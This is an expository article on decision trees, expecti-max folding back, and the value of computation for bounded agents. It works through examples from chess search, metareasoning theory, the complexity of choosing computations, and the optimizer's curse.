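# Expecti-max decision analysis and bounded agents: valuing deliberation when the best computed option may not be chosen

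## Decision trees, computations and the assumption about later choices

Decision analysis is a method for choosing among acts whose results depend on chance and on further choices. The analyst draws the possibilities as a tree, assigns a number to each possible ending, and works back from the endings to find the value of each act now available to the agent. When an act leads to another choice, its value depends on what the agent will choose then, and the analyst normally assumes that the agent will take the best option available at that point. This assumption may be accurate enough for a firm that will review a project on two or three fixed dates. It is a stronger assumption for a bounded agent, one whose limited time, memory or accuracy affects what it chooses, and stronger still when the later choices are about whether to keep thinking.

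### Expected utility and folding back

According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, an introduction to the field, Pascal argued that a rational person picks the option with the highest expected monetary value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli later replaced money with utility, a measure of a person's overall well-being, because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the dollars they receive. A guaranteed $36 has a utility of 6. A coin toss for $100 or nothing pays $50 on average, but its expected utility is only ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so this person should take the $36. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

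A decision tree represents acts that unfold in stages. The agent picks the branch at a decision node, and chance determines it at a chance node according to stated probabilities. Games also have nodes where an opponent picks the branch. Terminal nodes, where the tree ends, have utilities.

To solve the tree, the analyst folds it back, starting at the ends and moving towards the root, replacing each node with its value. This works because one number can take the place of a whole subtree. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' reference wiki, describes the expected value as a surrogate for the entire chance node. The course notes *Decision Trees* give a simple example. A firm can build a big plant, which earns $80 million if demand is high and loses $10 million if it is low, or a small plant, which earns $40 million or $20 million respectively. The probability of high demand is 0.6.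 The big plant's chance node folds back to 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 10 = 44 and the small plant's to 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32, so the firm should build the big plant.

Written out as a recursion, the value V of a node *n* with branches leading to nodes *c* is:

- at a terminal node, V(*n*) = U(*n*);
- at a chance node, V(*n*) = the sum over *c* of P(*c* | *n*) × V(*c*);
- at one of the agent's decision nodes, V(*n*) = the largest V(*c*);
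- at an opponent's node, V(*n*) = the smallest V(*c*).

Expecti-max is this procedure for a tree with chance nodes and the agent's own decision nodes. Minimax is the procedure for two players with opposed interests and no dice, as in chess. (A game such as backgammon needs all four rules. Frank (1994), in *Advances in Decision-Theoretic AI*, a master's thesis at MIT, points out that adding chance nodes to minimax is easy provided the numbers behave like utilities. Without chance nodes only their order matters.)

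Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked a small example of minimax. White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions scored from White's side. If Black replies as well as possible, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A longer analysis takes the maximum over White's first move, the minimum over Black's reply, the maximum over White's second move, and so on. A program playing White is then predicting its own second move as well as Black's replies.

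### A safe act, a risky act and a later choice

In a simple decision tree, an agent chooses now between a safe act worth 6 and a risky act that leads to a second decision node, where the agent will choose between an option worth 10 and an option worth 0. All three numbers are utilities, and the tree has no chance nodes. Expecti-max replaces the second decision node with the larger of 10 and 0. The risky act is then worth 10, and the agent should take it.

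The agent gets the 10 only with follow-through, which means taking, at the later choice point, the option that the analysis marked as best. Suppose it does so with probability *p* and otherwise takes the option worth 0. The risky act is now worth

*p* × 10 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 10*p*,

and the safe act is better whenever *p* is below 0.6. An agent with *p* = 0.9 should still take the risk, which is worth 9 to it. An agent with *p* = 0.5 is back with the coin toss: it can have 6 for certain, and if it trusts the expecti-max figure it will give that up for an average of 5.

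The arithmetic changes only slightly. The second decision node becomes a chance node, with choice probabilities (a forecast of how likely the agent is to take each option) in place of nature's probabilities. Expecti-max is the special case in which the best option has a choice probability of 1.

The risky act has the higher expected value only if *p*, the probability that the agent follows through, exceeds (*s* − *w*) / (*b* − *w*), where *s* is the value of the safe act, *b* and *w* are the values of the better and worse later options, and *s* lies between them. With *s* = 6 and *b* = 10, lowering *w* from 0 to −20 raises this threshold from 0.6 to about 0.87. Expecti-max still values the risky act at 10, because it counts only the best later option. Underestimating *p* can also lead the agent to choose the worse act. If *w* is 0 and an agent follows through nine times in ten but puts *p*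 at 0.5, it will settle for 6 and forgo 3 on average.

An agent at the first node has to forecast its own choice at the second, unless it can resolve now to take the 10 and that resolution will bind it later. If the resolution does bind, *p* is 1 and the second node is not a separate choice. The agent uses the maximum at the first node to decide what to do, but taking the maximum at the second node only predicts what the agent will do when it gets there, and that prediction can be wrong.

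### Trees too large to finish

Most decision trees of practical interest are too large to fold back from their true endings. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10³ possibilities, and a 40-move game has roughly 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

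Shannon's remedy was to stop the analysis after a set number of moves and give each position reached a leaf estimate, an approximate value that stands in for the unexamined rest of the tree. The illustrative formula in the 1950 paper counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes the difference between the two sides, and adjusts for weak pawns and the number of legal moves each side has. Folding back then works as before, with leaf estimates in place of utilities. Shannon warned that such a formula means little in the middle of an exchange, because it counts a player who has just captured a queen and is about to lose one in return as a queen ahead.

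If the leaf estimates are exact, the folded-back values are exact too, but then the agent hardly needs to search, because it could just compare the positions one move ahead. Frank knew of no general theoretical reason why minimax should give good values further up the tree when the estimates are inexact. Dana Nau, whose work Frank reviews, modelled leaf estimates as true values plus independent errors and proved that, in that model, searching deeper brings the choice of move closer to random. Real game programs, however, have mostly played better with deeper search. One explanation is that neighbouring positions in a real game have related values, unlike those in Nau's first model.

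Frank identified assumptions under which minimax with leaf estimates is at least consistent. They are that each estimate is the player's present expected utility if play reaches that position, that the opponent has the same estimates, and that neither player will revise them before play gets there. Both sides' later choices are then predictable, at least in value, and folding back gives the right expectation. Shannon's program violates the last assumption. It plays the first move of its best line and searches again from the new position at its next turn, so its second move comes from a search that reaches further than the one that predicted it.

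Frank informally defended minimax by saying that it errs on the side of caution. This is true at the opponent's nodes, where a real opponent's blunder leaves the player better off than the analysis predicted, but a blunder at one of the player's own later nodes leaves the player worse off. Frank's only remark about the player's own nodes was that a player at least knows it will keep trying to maximise its utility. This is usually true, but *p* in the small tree is the probability that the agent takes the 10, and it may try to do so and fail.

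### Reasoning steps as actions

Searching a tree takes time, and an agent has some choice over how to spend it. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed treating each search step as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, distinguishes external actions, such as opening a door, which change the world outside the agent, from internal actions, such as writing data to a memory location or strengthening a synapse. Computations are the internal actions that may help the agent choose better external ones. They compete with external actions because both can use the same time and energy.

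*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. An automated assistant must recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no treatment, she may go into cardiac arrest. If she is not in failure and is put on the ventilator, she may be hard to wean from it, with a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The expected utilities of treating and not treating both depend on the probability of respiratory failure, and they are equal at some threshold. Above it, the assistant should recommend treatment. An ordinary decision tree can represent this choice, but the assistant must calculate the probability from a large medical model, which is slow. At each moment it therefore has a third option, to keep computing while the patient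 waits. More computing may move the probability across the threshold, but if she is in failure, the delay also makes treatment less useful.

An agent must also decide which computation to run next and when to stop and act. The part of the agent that makes this decision is the metalevel. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that James Matheson and I. J. Good each observed in 1968 that decision theory could be applied to this decision, Good with chess in mind. Hay and colleagues formulate it as, in effect, another tree. Each decision node is the list of results the agent has obtained so far. At each of these nodes, the agent can run one of the available computations, which carries a utility penalty, or stop. A chance node follows every computation, since the agent does not know the result in advance. When the agent stops, it takes the external action whose estimated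 utility is then highest.

Folding back therefore applies to thinking under the same rules, with the same assumption about later choices. Taking a maximum at every metalevel decision node assumes a perfect metalevel, one that always chooses the continuation with the highest expected value. Taking another maximum at the end assumes that the agent will then choose the action with the highest computed value.

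The small tree can be read this way with its numbers unchanged. The safe act is to act at once on the current best option, which yields 6. The risky act is to begin a long analysis. If the agent finishes the analysis and acts on the result, it gets 10, after a deduction for the time spent. If it breaks off halfway and acts on a misleading interim answer, it gets 0. A perfect metalevel would begin the analysis, but an agent that finishes such analyses less than six times in ten would do better to act at once.

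Working programs rarely fold back the whole metalevel tree. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first published in 1990) describes a simpler loop for the board game Othello. The program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value (benefit minus cost) until none has a positive value, then plays the move that looks best. A computation's benefit still depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the loop also requires an assumption about later choices.

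Computations cannot always be clearly separated from external actions. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, adopts the cost-benefit view of computation but does not count every tool call as a computation, because one call may both return information and carry out actions in the interface.

### The agent's question and the modeller's

An agent must make an assumption about its later choices before it can value any act or computation that leaves it with something still to decide. A modeller, someone outside the agent who predicts its choices or infers its aims, must make one too.

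Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that economists have used perfect rationality as an abstract model for forecasting and for designing markets, and that it lets them prove theorems about markets in equilibrium. A perfectly rational agent maximises its expected utility at every instant, given its information. Choosing takes computation, which takes time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Herbert Simon had similarly objected to the economists' model because real economic agents have limited time and limited powers of deliberation.

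Assuming perfect follow-through can lead a modeller to underestimate how much an agent values an option, as the small tree shows. Suppose the modeller knows the layout of the tree but not the utility of the best later option, and sees the agent take the safe 6. A modeller who assumes perfect follow-through would conclude that the later option is worth at most 6 to the agent. But an agent that values the later option at 10 and expects to take it only half the time would also take the safe 6.

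A modeller may therefore need two forecasts where the agent needs one: what the agent will do at the second node, and what it expected to do there when it chose at the first. These can differ. An agent with *p* = 0.3 that assumes it will follow through will choose the risky act expecting 10, but will get 3 on average. A modeller who assumes the agent predicts its own behaviour accurately will wrongly predict the safe act, while one who shares the agent's confidence will correctly predict the risky act but overestimate its payoff.

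## Putting a value on a computation

In the small tree with a safe and a risky act, the utilities were given. An agent deciding whether to think isn't given a utility for thinking, because a computation does nothing useful in the world by itself. In the journal article *Principles of metareasoning* and the third chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, both published in 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to value a computation. When a computation may lead to more thinking, their formula includes a forecast of what the agent will do next. Changing only this forecast can change whether the agent should think or act at once.

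### What a computation can change

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the book's notation. At any moment the agent has a current best external action, α, which it would take if it stopped thinking. Taking α now leads to a state of the world [α], and running a computation S leads to a state [S]. The value of the computation is the difference in utility:

V(S) = U([S]) − U([α]).

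Utility here depends only on the world outside the agent, so knowing more has no value in itself. A computation affects utility by taking time and because it may lead the agent to a different external action. It is a waste if it cannot change the action, or if the delay lowers utility by more than the change of action raises it.

The framework assumes that the agent knows what state each external action leads to but not how good that state is. In chess, for example, the rules determine the position after each move, but the player may not know which side that position favors.

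To separate the two effects, Russell and Wefald give each external action *A* an intrinsic utility, U_I(*A*), which is its utility if the agent takes it without delay. Taking *A* after the computation S is then worth U_I(*A*) − C(*A*, S), where C is the cost of having waited. If that cost is the same for every action and depends only on the length of the computation, |S|, it becomes a time cost, TC(|S|). Writing α_S for the action that the agent prefers after S, the value of the computation is

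V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|), where Δ(S) = U_I(α_S) − U_I(α).

Δ(S) is the benefit of the computation. The split suits chess played on a clock, where a minute of thought uses up a minute whichever move the player then makes, but not the intensive-care case of Horvitz and colleagues. There, a long enough delay makes the ventilator useless to a patient in respiratory failure but does no harm to a patient who does not need it. The cost of a minute's computing therefore depends on the patient's condition and on what the assistant recommends, so the analyst has to keep the more general C(*A*, S). Horvitz and colleagues accordingly subtract a separate cost only when benefit and cost combine by addition.

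### Estimating the benefit in advance

An agent that knew the utilities in these formulas would have no need to think. In practice it has to forecast how a computation will change its estimates. Russell gives the formula for a game program that is considering a closer look at some move other than its current favourite. If *m* is the estimated value of the favourite and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate *x*, the expected benefit is

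∫ *p*(*x*) (*x* − *m*) d*x*, with *x* running from *m* upwards.

A new estimate for another move adds value only if it exceeds *m*, because otherwise the program keeps its favourite. Suppose the favourite is worth 5 and the other move 4, and the computation will raise the 4 to 7 with probability ¼ or lower it to 3 with probability ¾. The expected benefit is ¼ × (7 − 5) = 0.5, so the computation is worth running if running it loses less value than that. A computation that could raise the 4 no higher than 5 would have no benefit, however uncertain its result. Re-evaluating the favourite helps only if its estimate may fall below that of the next-best move.

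The agent has to judge both the old action and the new one by the estimates it holds after the computation. If a computation raises the estimate of every available action by 2, the agent expects a better outcome but makes the same choice, so the benefit is zero. If a computation lowers the estimate of the favourite from 5 to 1 and the agent switches to an action worth 4, it expects a worse outcome than before, but the benefit is 4 minus 1, or 3.

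The benefit is never negative when measured by the agent's new estimates, because the agent switches only to an action that now looks better. But a faulty or unlucky computation may lead the agent to give up a good action for a bad one, which makes the benefit negative when measured by the true utilities. An analyst who knows the true utilities can count that loss, but the agent cannot see it at the time.

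### Complete and partial computations

The formula for V(S) does not specify what happens after S. Russell and Wefald call S a complete computation if the agent follows it immediately with an external action. In that case, U([S]) is the utility of taking α_S in the state that S produces, written U([α_S, [S]]).

Most steps of reasoning are partial computations, after which the agent may go on thinking. For these, let T be a possible continuation, S.T the whole sequence of S followed by T, P(T) the probability that the agent runs T, and α_T the external action it takes at the end. Then

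U([S]) = the sum over T of P(T) × U([α_T, [S.T]]).

One of the continuations is the empty one, in which the agent does no more computation and acts. The complete computation is the special case in which the empty continuation has probability 1.

Liu notes that without this formula, it is hard to assign credit to the steps of a longer analysis. If a program examines ten positions and changes its move only after the tenth, a step-by-step account would credit the whole benefit to the tenth step and treat the other nine as wasted computation, even though the tenth might have changed nothing without them. The sum over continuations gives an early step credit for the later steps that the agent is likely to take after it.

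The probabilities P(T) are choice probabilities applied to thinking. They depend partly on the results of the computations, which the agent does not control, and partly on how its metalevel will use those results. Two agents with the same available computations, costs and current best action can therefore correctly assign different values to S if one makes better use of interim results.

### The single-step assumption

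A program that had to list every possible continuation of its deliberation before each step would spend most of its time listing them. In their 1989 work on game-tree search, Russell and Wefald avoided this by valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it (the single-step assumption). The sum over continuations then has only one term, so the program doesn't need to forecast later computations. Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption is untenable in general, but MGSS*, the program they built on it, soundly beat an Othello program that used alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result.

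A program that uses single-step values assumes at each step that it will stop computing after that step. This assumption is usually false, because after running a step whose single-step value was positive, the program values the remaining steps again and often runs another. The assumption is correct only for the last step.

The error tends to make an agent stop too early. Hay and colleagues explain that changing an agent's choice of external action often takes more than one computation. In a chess position, for example, the current best move might be worth 5. A rival move is worth 9 if two separate defences both fail and 0 if either works, and the agent gives each defence an even and independent chance of working. The rival's expected utility is ¼ × 9 = 2.25. The agent can check either defence at a cost of 0.5. If it finds that one defence fails, the rival's expected utility rises to 4.5,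 still below 5. One check can never change the move, so under the single-step assumption each check has a value of −0.5, and the agent plays its current best move without checking either defence.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Learning to select computations* (2017), where someone must decide whether to evacuate a town threatened by a tornado. Wrongly deciding to stay would be very harmful, so one simulation of the storm may not give enough confidence to cancel the evacuation, while two or more could. They add that choosing each computation as if it were the last is optimal when returns diminish, so that each computation improves the decision less than the one before. In the chess position the returns increase, since the first check doesn't improve the decision unless the agent also makes the second.

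Hay and colleagues proved that if an agent using the single-step assumption would compute at some point, an agent with an optimal metalevel would compute there too. The optimal agent could always run the same computation and then stop, so it can gain at least as much as the single-step estimate. A bounded agent has no such guarantee, because if it tends to carry on with useless computations, it may lose more after the first step than it gains from that step.

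### From a sum over continuations to an expecti-max tree

Checking the first defence in the chess position is worthwhile if the agent uses the result well. To show this, the analyst has to break each continuation into its choices and results, as Hay and colleagues do in their metalevel tree.

Folding back starts with the second check. If the first defence has failed, the second check gives the agent an even chance of finding a move worth 9 or keeping its original move, worth 5. The average is 7, or 6.5 after deducting 0.5 for the check. This is more than the 5 from acting at once, so the agent should make the second check. If the first defence works, the rival move is worth 0, and the agent should stop and play its original move. The first check is therefore worth ½ × 6.5 + ½ × 5 − 0.5 = 5.25, and its value of computation is 5.25 − 5 = +0.25.

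In general, let *n* be the list of results so far, B(*n*) the estimated utility of the best external action given those results, and *k*(*c*) the cost of computation *c*. With a perfect metalevel, the value of *n* is the largest of the following:

- B(*n*), for stopping now;
- for each available computation *c*, the sum over its results *e* of P(*e* | *n*, *c*) × V(*n* with *e* added), minus *k*(*c*).

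This is an expecti-max tree over computations. A forecast of a bounded agent uses the same tree, but at each decision node it replaces the largest value with an average of the options' values, weighted by the probability that the agent chooses each option.

*Games*, from the course notes for Stanford's artificial intelligence class CS221, presents expecti-max as a way to find an agent's best policy (a rule for what it does at each node) when none is given. In the notes' example, the opponent replies at random and the agent's three moves have average payoffs of 0, 2 and 5, so the game is worth 5 to the agent if it picks the best move. If the agent also moved at random, the game would be worth only about 2.3.

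The forecast value cannot exceed the perfect one. The two are equal at the ends of the tree, where the agent stops. At a chance node, both use the same probabilities, so if the forecast is no higher on any branch, it is no higher on average. At a decision node, the forecast is a weighted average of the options' forecast values, none of which exceeds the corresponding perfect value. The average therefore cannot exceed the highest of those perfect values, which is the perfect value of the node. Repeating these steps back to the root shows that the forecast is no higher at any node. The two are equal only when the agent is certain to take a best option at every node it might reach. Hay and colleagues define the optimal value as the least upper bound of the values of all possible policies, so the same relation holds by definition.

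The proof requires both calculations to use the same utilities, costs and probabilities for results. An agent's own forecast might well exceed the true perfect value if the agent overrates its computations. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the metalevel's own decisions, which are also computations and could need managing themselves.

Even a perfect metalevel cannot know the result of a computation in advance, so the continuation it chooses may still turn out badly. In the chess position, half of the second checks find a working defence, and each of those wastes 0.5. If the analyst put the maximum in the wrong place and assumed that the agent would make the second check only when it was going to succeed, they would value the first check at 0.375 instead of 0.25. No agent could achieve that figure, because it would have to know the result of the second check before making it.

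An agent's forecast must also account for the order of results and choices. If the agent always stops after the first defence works, and makes the second check with probability *q* after it fails, the value of the first check is 0.75*q* − 0.5. This is positive only when *q* is above two-thirds. If the agent always makes both checks, the value of the first check is zero. The gain of 0.25 at *q* = 1 therefore comes entirely from skipping the second check when the first defence works.

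Even a perfect metalevel can gain only a limited amount. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of perfect computation as the gain from having the final answer instantly and at no cost. In the chess position it is ¼ × (9 − 5) = 1, since the agent would switch moves one time in four and gain 4 each time. Hay and colleagues proved that, when every computation has the same cost, an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most this kind of gain divided by that cost. Here the limit is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The perfect metalevel always makes the first check and makes the second one half the time, so it averages 1.5.

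Later authors often define the value of a computation by assuming a perfect metalevel. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) credits Russell and Wefald with defining this value as the expected improvement in decision quality from performing the computation "and continuing optimally", minus its cost. That definition omits P(T) because it fixes in advance what the agent will do next. The formula in Liu's summary is more general, since P(T) can describe any agent, including one that continues badly. The difference matters when an agent relies on a value calculated under the 2021 definition but doesn't continue optimally.

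### One computation, four values

In this example, acting now on the current best option is worth 5. A computation S costs 1 and does not by itself change the agent's choice, so if the agent stops after S it nets 5 − 1 = 4. It may instead run T1, which costs another 1 and leads it to an action worth 10, for a net 8. Or it may run T2, which costs another 2 and leaves its choice as it was, for a net 2. (T2 could equally be a computation that costs 1 and misleads the agent into an action worth 4. The net would be the same.)

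The analyst knows these figures but the agent does not. An agent that already knew of an action worth 10 would take it without further thought. Under each assumption, the value of S is the expected net utility after S minus the utility of 5 from acting now.

| Assumption about what follows S | Expected utility after S | Value of S | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect metalevel: T1 for certain | 8 | +3 | Runs S |
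| T1 with probability 0.5, T2 0.3, stop 0.2 | 5.4 | +0.4 | Runs S |
| T1 with probability 0.4, T2 0.4, stop 0.2 | 4.8 | −0.2 | Acts now |
| Single-step assumption: stop for certain | 4 | −1 | Acts now |

The figure of 5.4 is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, and 4.8 is the same sum with the other probabilities.

An agent that assumes a perfect metalevel runs S and expects to end up with 8. If it then runs T1 half the time, T2 three times in ten and nothing otherwise, running S is still the right decision, but the average result is 5.4. The overestimate does no harm while S is the only computation available. If the agent could instead run a computation with a reliable value of +1, it would still choose S for its apparent value of +3 and gain only 0.4 on average, which is 0.6 less than the alternative.

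If the agent's real probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, relying on the perfect-metalevel figure makes it give up a certain 5 for an average of 4.8, even with nothing else on offer. Shifting 0.1 of probability between T1 and T2 changes the value of S by 0.6, enough here to reverse the decision. With the probability of stopping held at 0.2, S is worthwhile only if the agent runs T1 more than about 43 per cent of the time.

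An agent using the single-step assumption acts now in every case. By doing so, it forgoes 3 if its metalevel is perfect and 0.4 if the more favourable forecast is accurate. If the less favourable forecast is accurate, acting now is the right choice, but the agent makes it only because it leaves out both the 8 from T1 and the 2 from T2. The single-step figure is also not a safe lower limit for a bounded agent, because an agent certain to run T2 after S would net 2, giving S a value of −3.

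For S to be worth +3, the agent must also have a reason to prefer T1 to T2 by the time it finishes S. The reason might come from the results of S, or from a record of how such computations have turned out before. If the agent cannot tell T1 from T2, no metalevel can do better than pick one at random, for an average of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. S is then worth nothing, even to an agent that makes no mistakes.

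## When perfect follow-through cannot be assumed

An agent that begins the computation S in the last example gains 3 only if three things then go right. It has to run T1 and not T2. T1 has to give the correct answer, which is that a certain action is worth 10. The agent then has to take that action. A chess player can fail in the same three ways, by spending the remaining time on the wrong line of play, by studying the right line but miscalculating it, or by finding the winning move and then, in a hurry, playing another. (Researchers have measured the last kind of failure in language models, which sometimes reason their way to one option and choose another.)

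The analyst can use these three failures to test the assumption of perfect follow-through. At each later choice point, the analyst estimates the probability that the agent runs the best computation, that the result is right if it does, and that the agent acts on a right result. If a failure at any step leads to the worse option, the product of these three probabilities is *p*, the probability of follow-through. The analyst then checks whether the agent's first choice is still the best at that *p*. In the small tree with a safe act worth 6 and a risky act worth 10 or 0, the risky act is better only if *p* exceeds 0.6. An agent that gets each step right five times in six has a *p* of about 0.58, so it should take the safe act.

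A wrong answer undermines the assumption of perfect follow-through only if the agent or the analyst has not allowed for it. If the agent knows that a check is wrong one time in ten, the analyst can include that error in the chance node after the check, and taking the maximum at the next decision node is still correct.

### The cost of choosing what to compute

An agent with limited time to think wants to spend it on the most useful computations. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that three versions of this problem are at least NP-hard. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) No one has found such a method or proved that none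 exists.

In the first version, the agent divides its time among several problems. Conitzer and Sandholm's example is a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city and a program that can improve any plan if it runs long enough. The company knows exactly how much each extra hour will save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore cannot find the best six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the best five-hour one.

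If each extra hour on a problem always saves less than the one before, the agent can quickly find the best way to divide its time, and the single-step assumption works well. But Conitzer and Sandholm note that many algorithms begin with a set-up phase in which the answer does not improve at all. This makes the problem harder, because the agent has to decide which set-up phases are worth the time, much as someone packing a bag decides which heavy items are worth their weight.

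In the second version, the agent has one choice to make and must decide which options to examine first. A robot can dig at one of three sites, or not dig, which is worth 1. Site A has a ⅛ chance of holding gold worth 5, site B a ½ chance of silver worth 3, and site C a ½ chance of copper worth 2. An empty hole is worth 0. The robot has five units of time. A test takes two units at A or C and three at B, and only the test at A can give a wrong result. The best plan is to test B first, then A if B has silver and C if it does not.

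This plan has an expected utility of about 2.28. A robot that starts with B but always gets the second test the wrong way round averages about 2.20, so poor follow-through loses only about 0.08 here, and the robot still does much better than the 1.5 it would get by digging at B untested. In general, though, even choosing the first test of the best plan is NP-hard, so planning only the next step does not avoid the problem. This is true even when the agent can test each option only once, each test has two possible results, and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

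In the third version, the agent has to find out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it walks away unless it is certain. It has time for two of three tests: checking whether it is indoors, dropping an object and listening for it to land, and trying to walk around the gap. The best plan is to drop the object first, then check whether it is indoors if it hears the object land, and try to walk around the gap if it doesn't. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3.

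If the robot drops the object and then picks the wrong second test, it cannot become certain of anything and gets 0. If it picks the right second test with probability *q*, dropping the object first is worth 5*q*/12. Checking first whether it is indoors is worth 1/3 whatever the robot does next, so dropping the object first is better only if *q* is above 0.8.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this third problem is NP-hard even when the robot's situation fixes the answer to every test, and PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The PSPACE-hardness proof starts from a game in which a player and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and the player tries to make the formula true. That game is an expecti-max tree,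 so an agent choosing its best sequence of tests may face a problem as hard as folding back a very large tree.

These results apply to the worst cases, and only to agents with a fixed time budget. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how hard the problem is when each computation instead reduces the agent's utility, as in the trees of Hay and colleagues. They also said that the results are not an argument against metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute. An agent may still choose its computations well on the problems it meets. But unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, no agent can always choose the best computations quickly.

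### The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent could try to choose its computations better by thinking harder about the choice. That thinking also takes time, so the agent has to decide how much of it to do, and then how long to spend on that decision. Leonard Savage raised the underlying problem in 1967 with the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know, so the person should compute the digit even if this costs more than the bet could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. As quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), he was inclined to believe that doing so would lead to paradox.

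Ian Hacking replied the same year. As Frank explains, Hacking gave up the requirement that people know all the consequences of what they know. Someone may know a fact and a rule that leads from it to a conclusion, but not know the conclusion because they have not put the two together. The bettor can then be uncertain about the digit of π even though it is mathematically determined. But the agent now has to decide which deductions to make, and Hacking saw that making this decision optimally might take as much work as making the deductions. Reasoning about how to make the decision only raises the same problem one level up. He was content to let the agent stop at an arbitrary level and use a quick approximation there. Frank found this unsatisfying as theory, because it leaves unclear what a limited agent is supposed to optimise.

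Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, looked for a model in which the regress ends. In one of his examples, an agent can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The modeller starts with these two actions and the agent's uncertainty about the prize, then adds every way the agent might try to resolve that uncertainty, such as running a calculation. The agent may not know how long the calculation will take, so the modeller adds that uncertainty too, along with the ways of resolving it, such as buying a book of algorithms. Lipman asked whether this process can reach a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

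Lipman proved that the series of levels always reaches a fixed point, where the list of the agent's options is complete and there is no higher level at which to ask how the agent decides. An infinite series of levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is not always enough, because a procedure could use one computation from each level and so belong to none of them. Lipman therefore continued the series with the transfinite numbers of set theory. His proof requires a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate in one computation. The modeller uses the levels to list the agent's options, and the agent does not have to think through them all. Once the list is complete, the modeller can assume without contradiction that the agent takes the option it thinks best.

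Lipman's result gives no method for constructing this set of options or finding the best one in it. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. An agent that expects the prime calculation to take a minute when it will take a year may begin it and still be optimal in Lipman's sense. The first two failures are therefore compatible with his model. Lipman excludes the third by assuming that an agent always takes the option it thinks best at the time, since otherwise it would act on whim and nobody could predict its behaviour.

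Even this assumption does not guarantee follow-through, because the agent may judge differently later. Suppose someone plans to check a calculation once more and then stop, but after the check decides that another one would be worthwhile. They depart from the plan even though they do what they think best each time. A forecast must therefore account for how the agent's judgement will change as well as what it thinks now. Philosophers have continued to propose ways out of the regress. For example, Thorstad (2022) seeks a single solution to it and other paradoxes about limited agents in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

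### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

An agent can run sensible computations, act on the results and still do worse than it expected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in ordinary decision analysis. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their first example, in which an agent estimates the values of three options whose true values are all 0. The errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, expect about 0.85 more than it gets.

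Even though nothing is wrong with any single estimate, picking the highest causes overvaluation because an option is more likely to rank first when its error is positive. The average overestimate is about 0.56 with only two options, each worth 0, and it grows with the number of options.

If the options differ in true value, the agent may also pick the wrong one. The table shows both effects for two options with the same kind of error.

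| Gap between the true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Average loss from sometimes choosing the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the options are equally good, the agent loses nothing by confusing them but overestimates what it will get. The overestimate almost disappears when the options differ greatly in value, and the agent rarely makes a mistake. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the numbers in their original paper but confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart.

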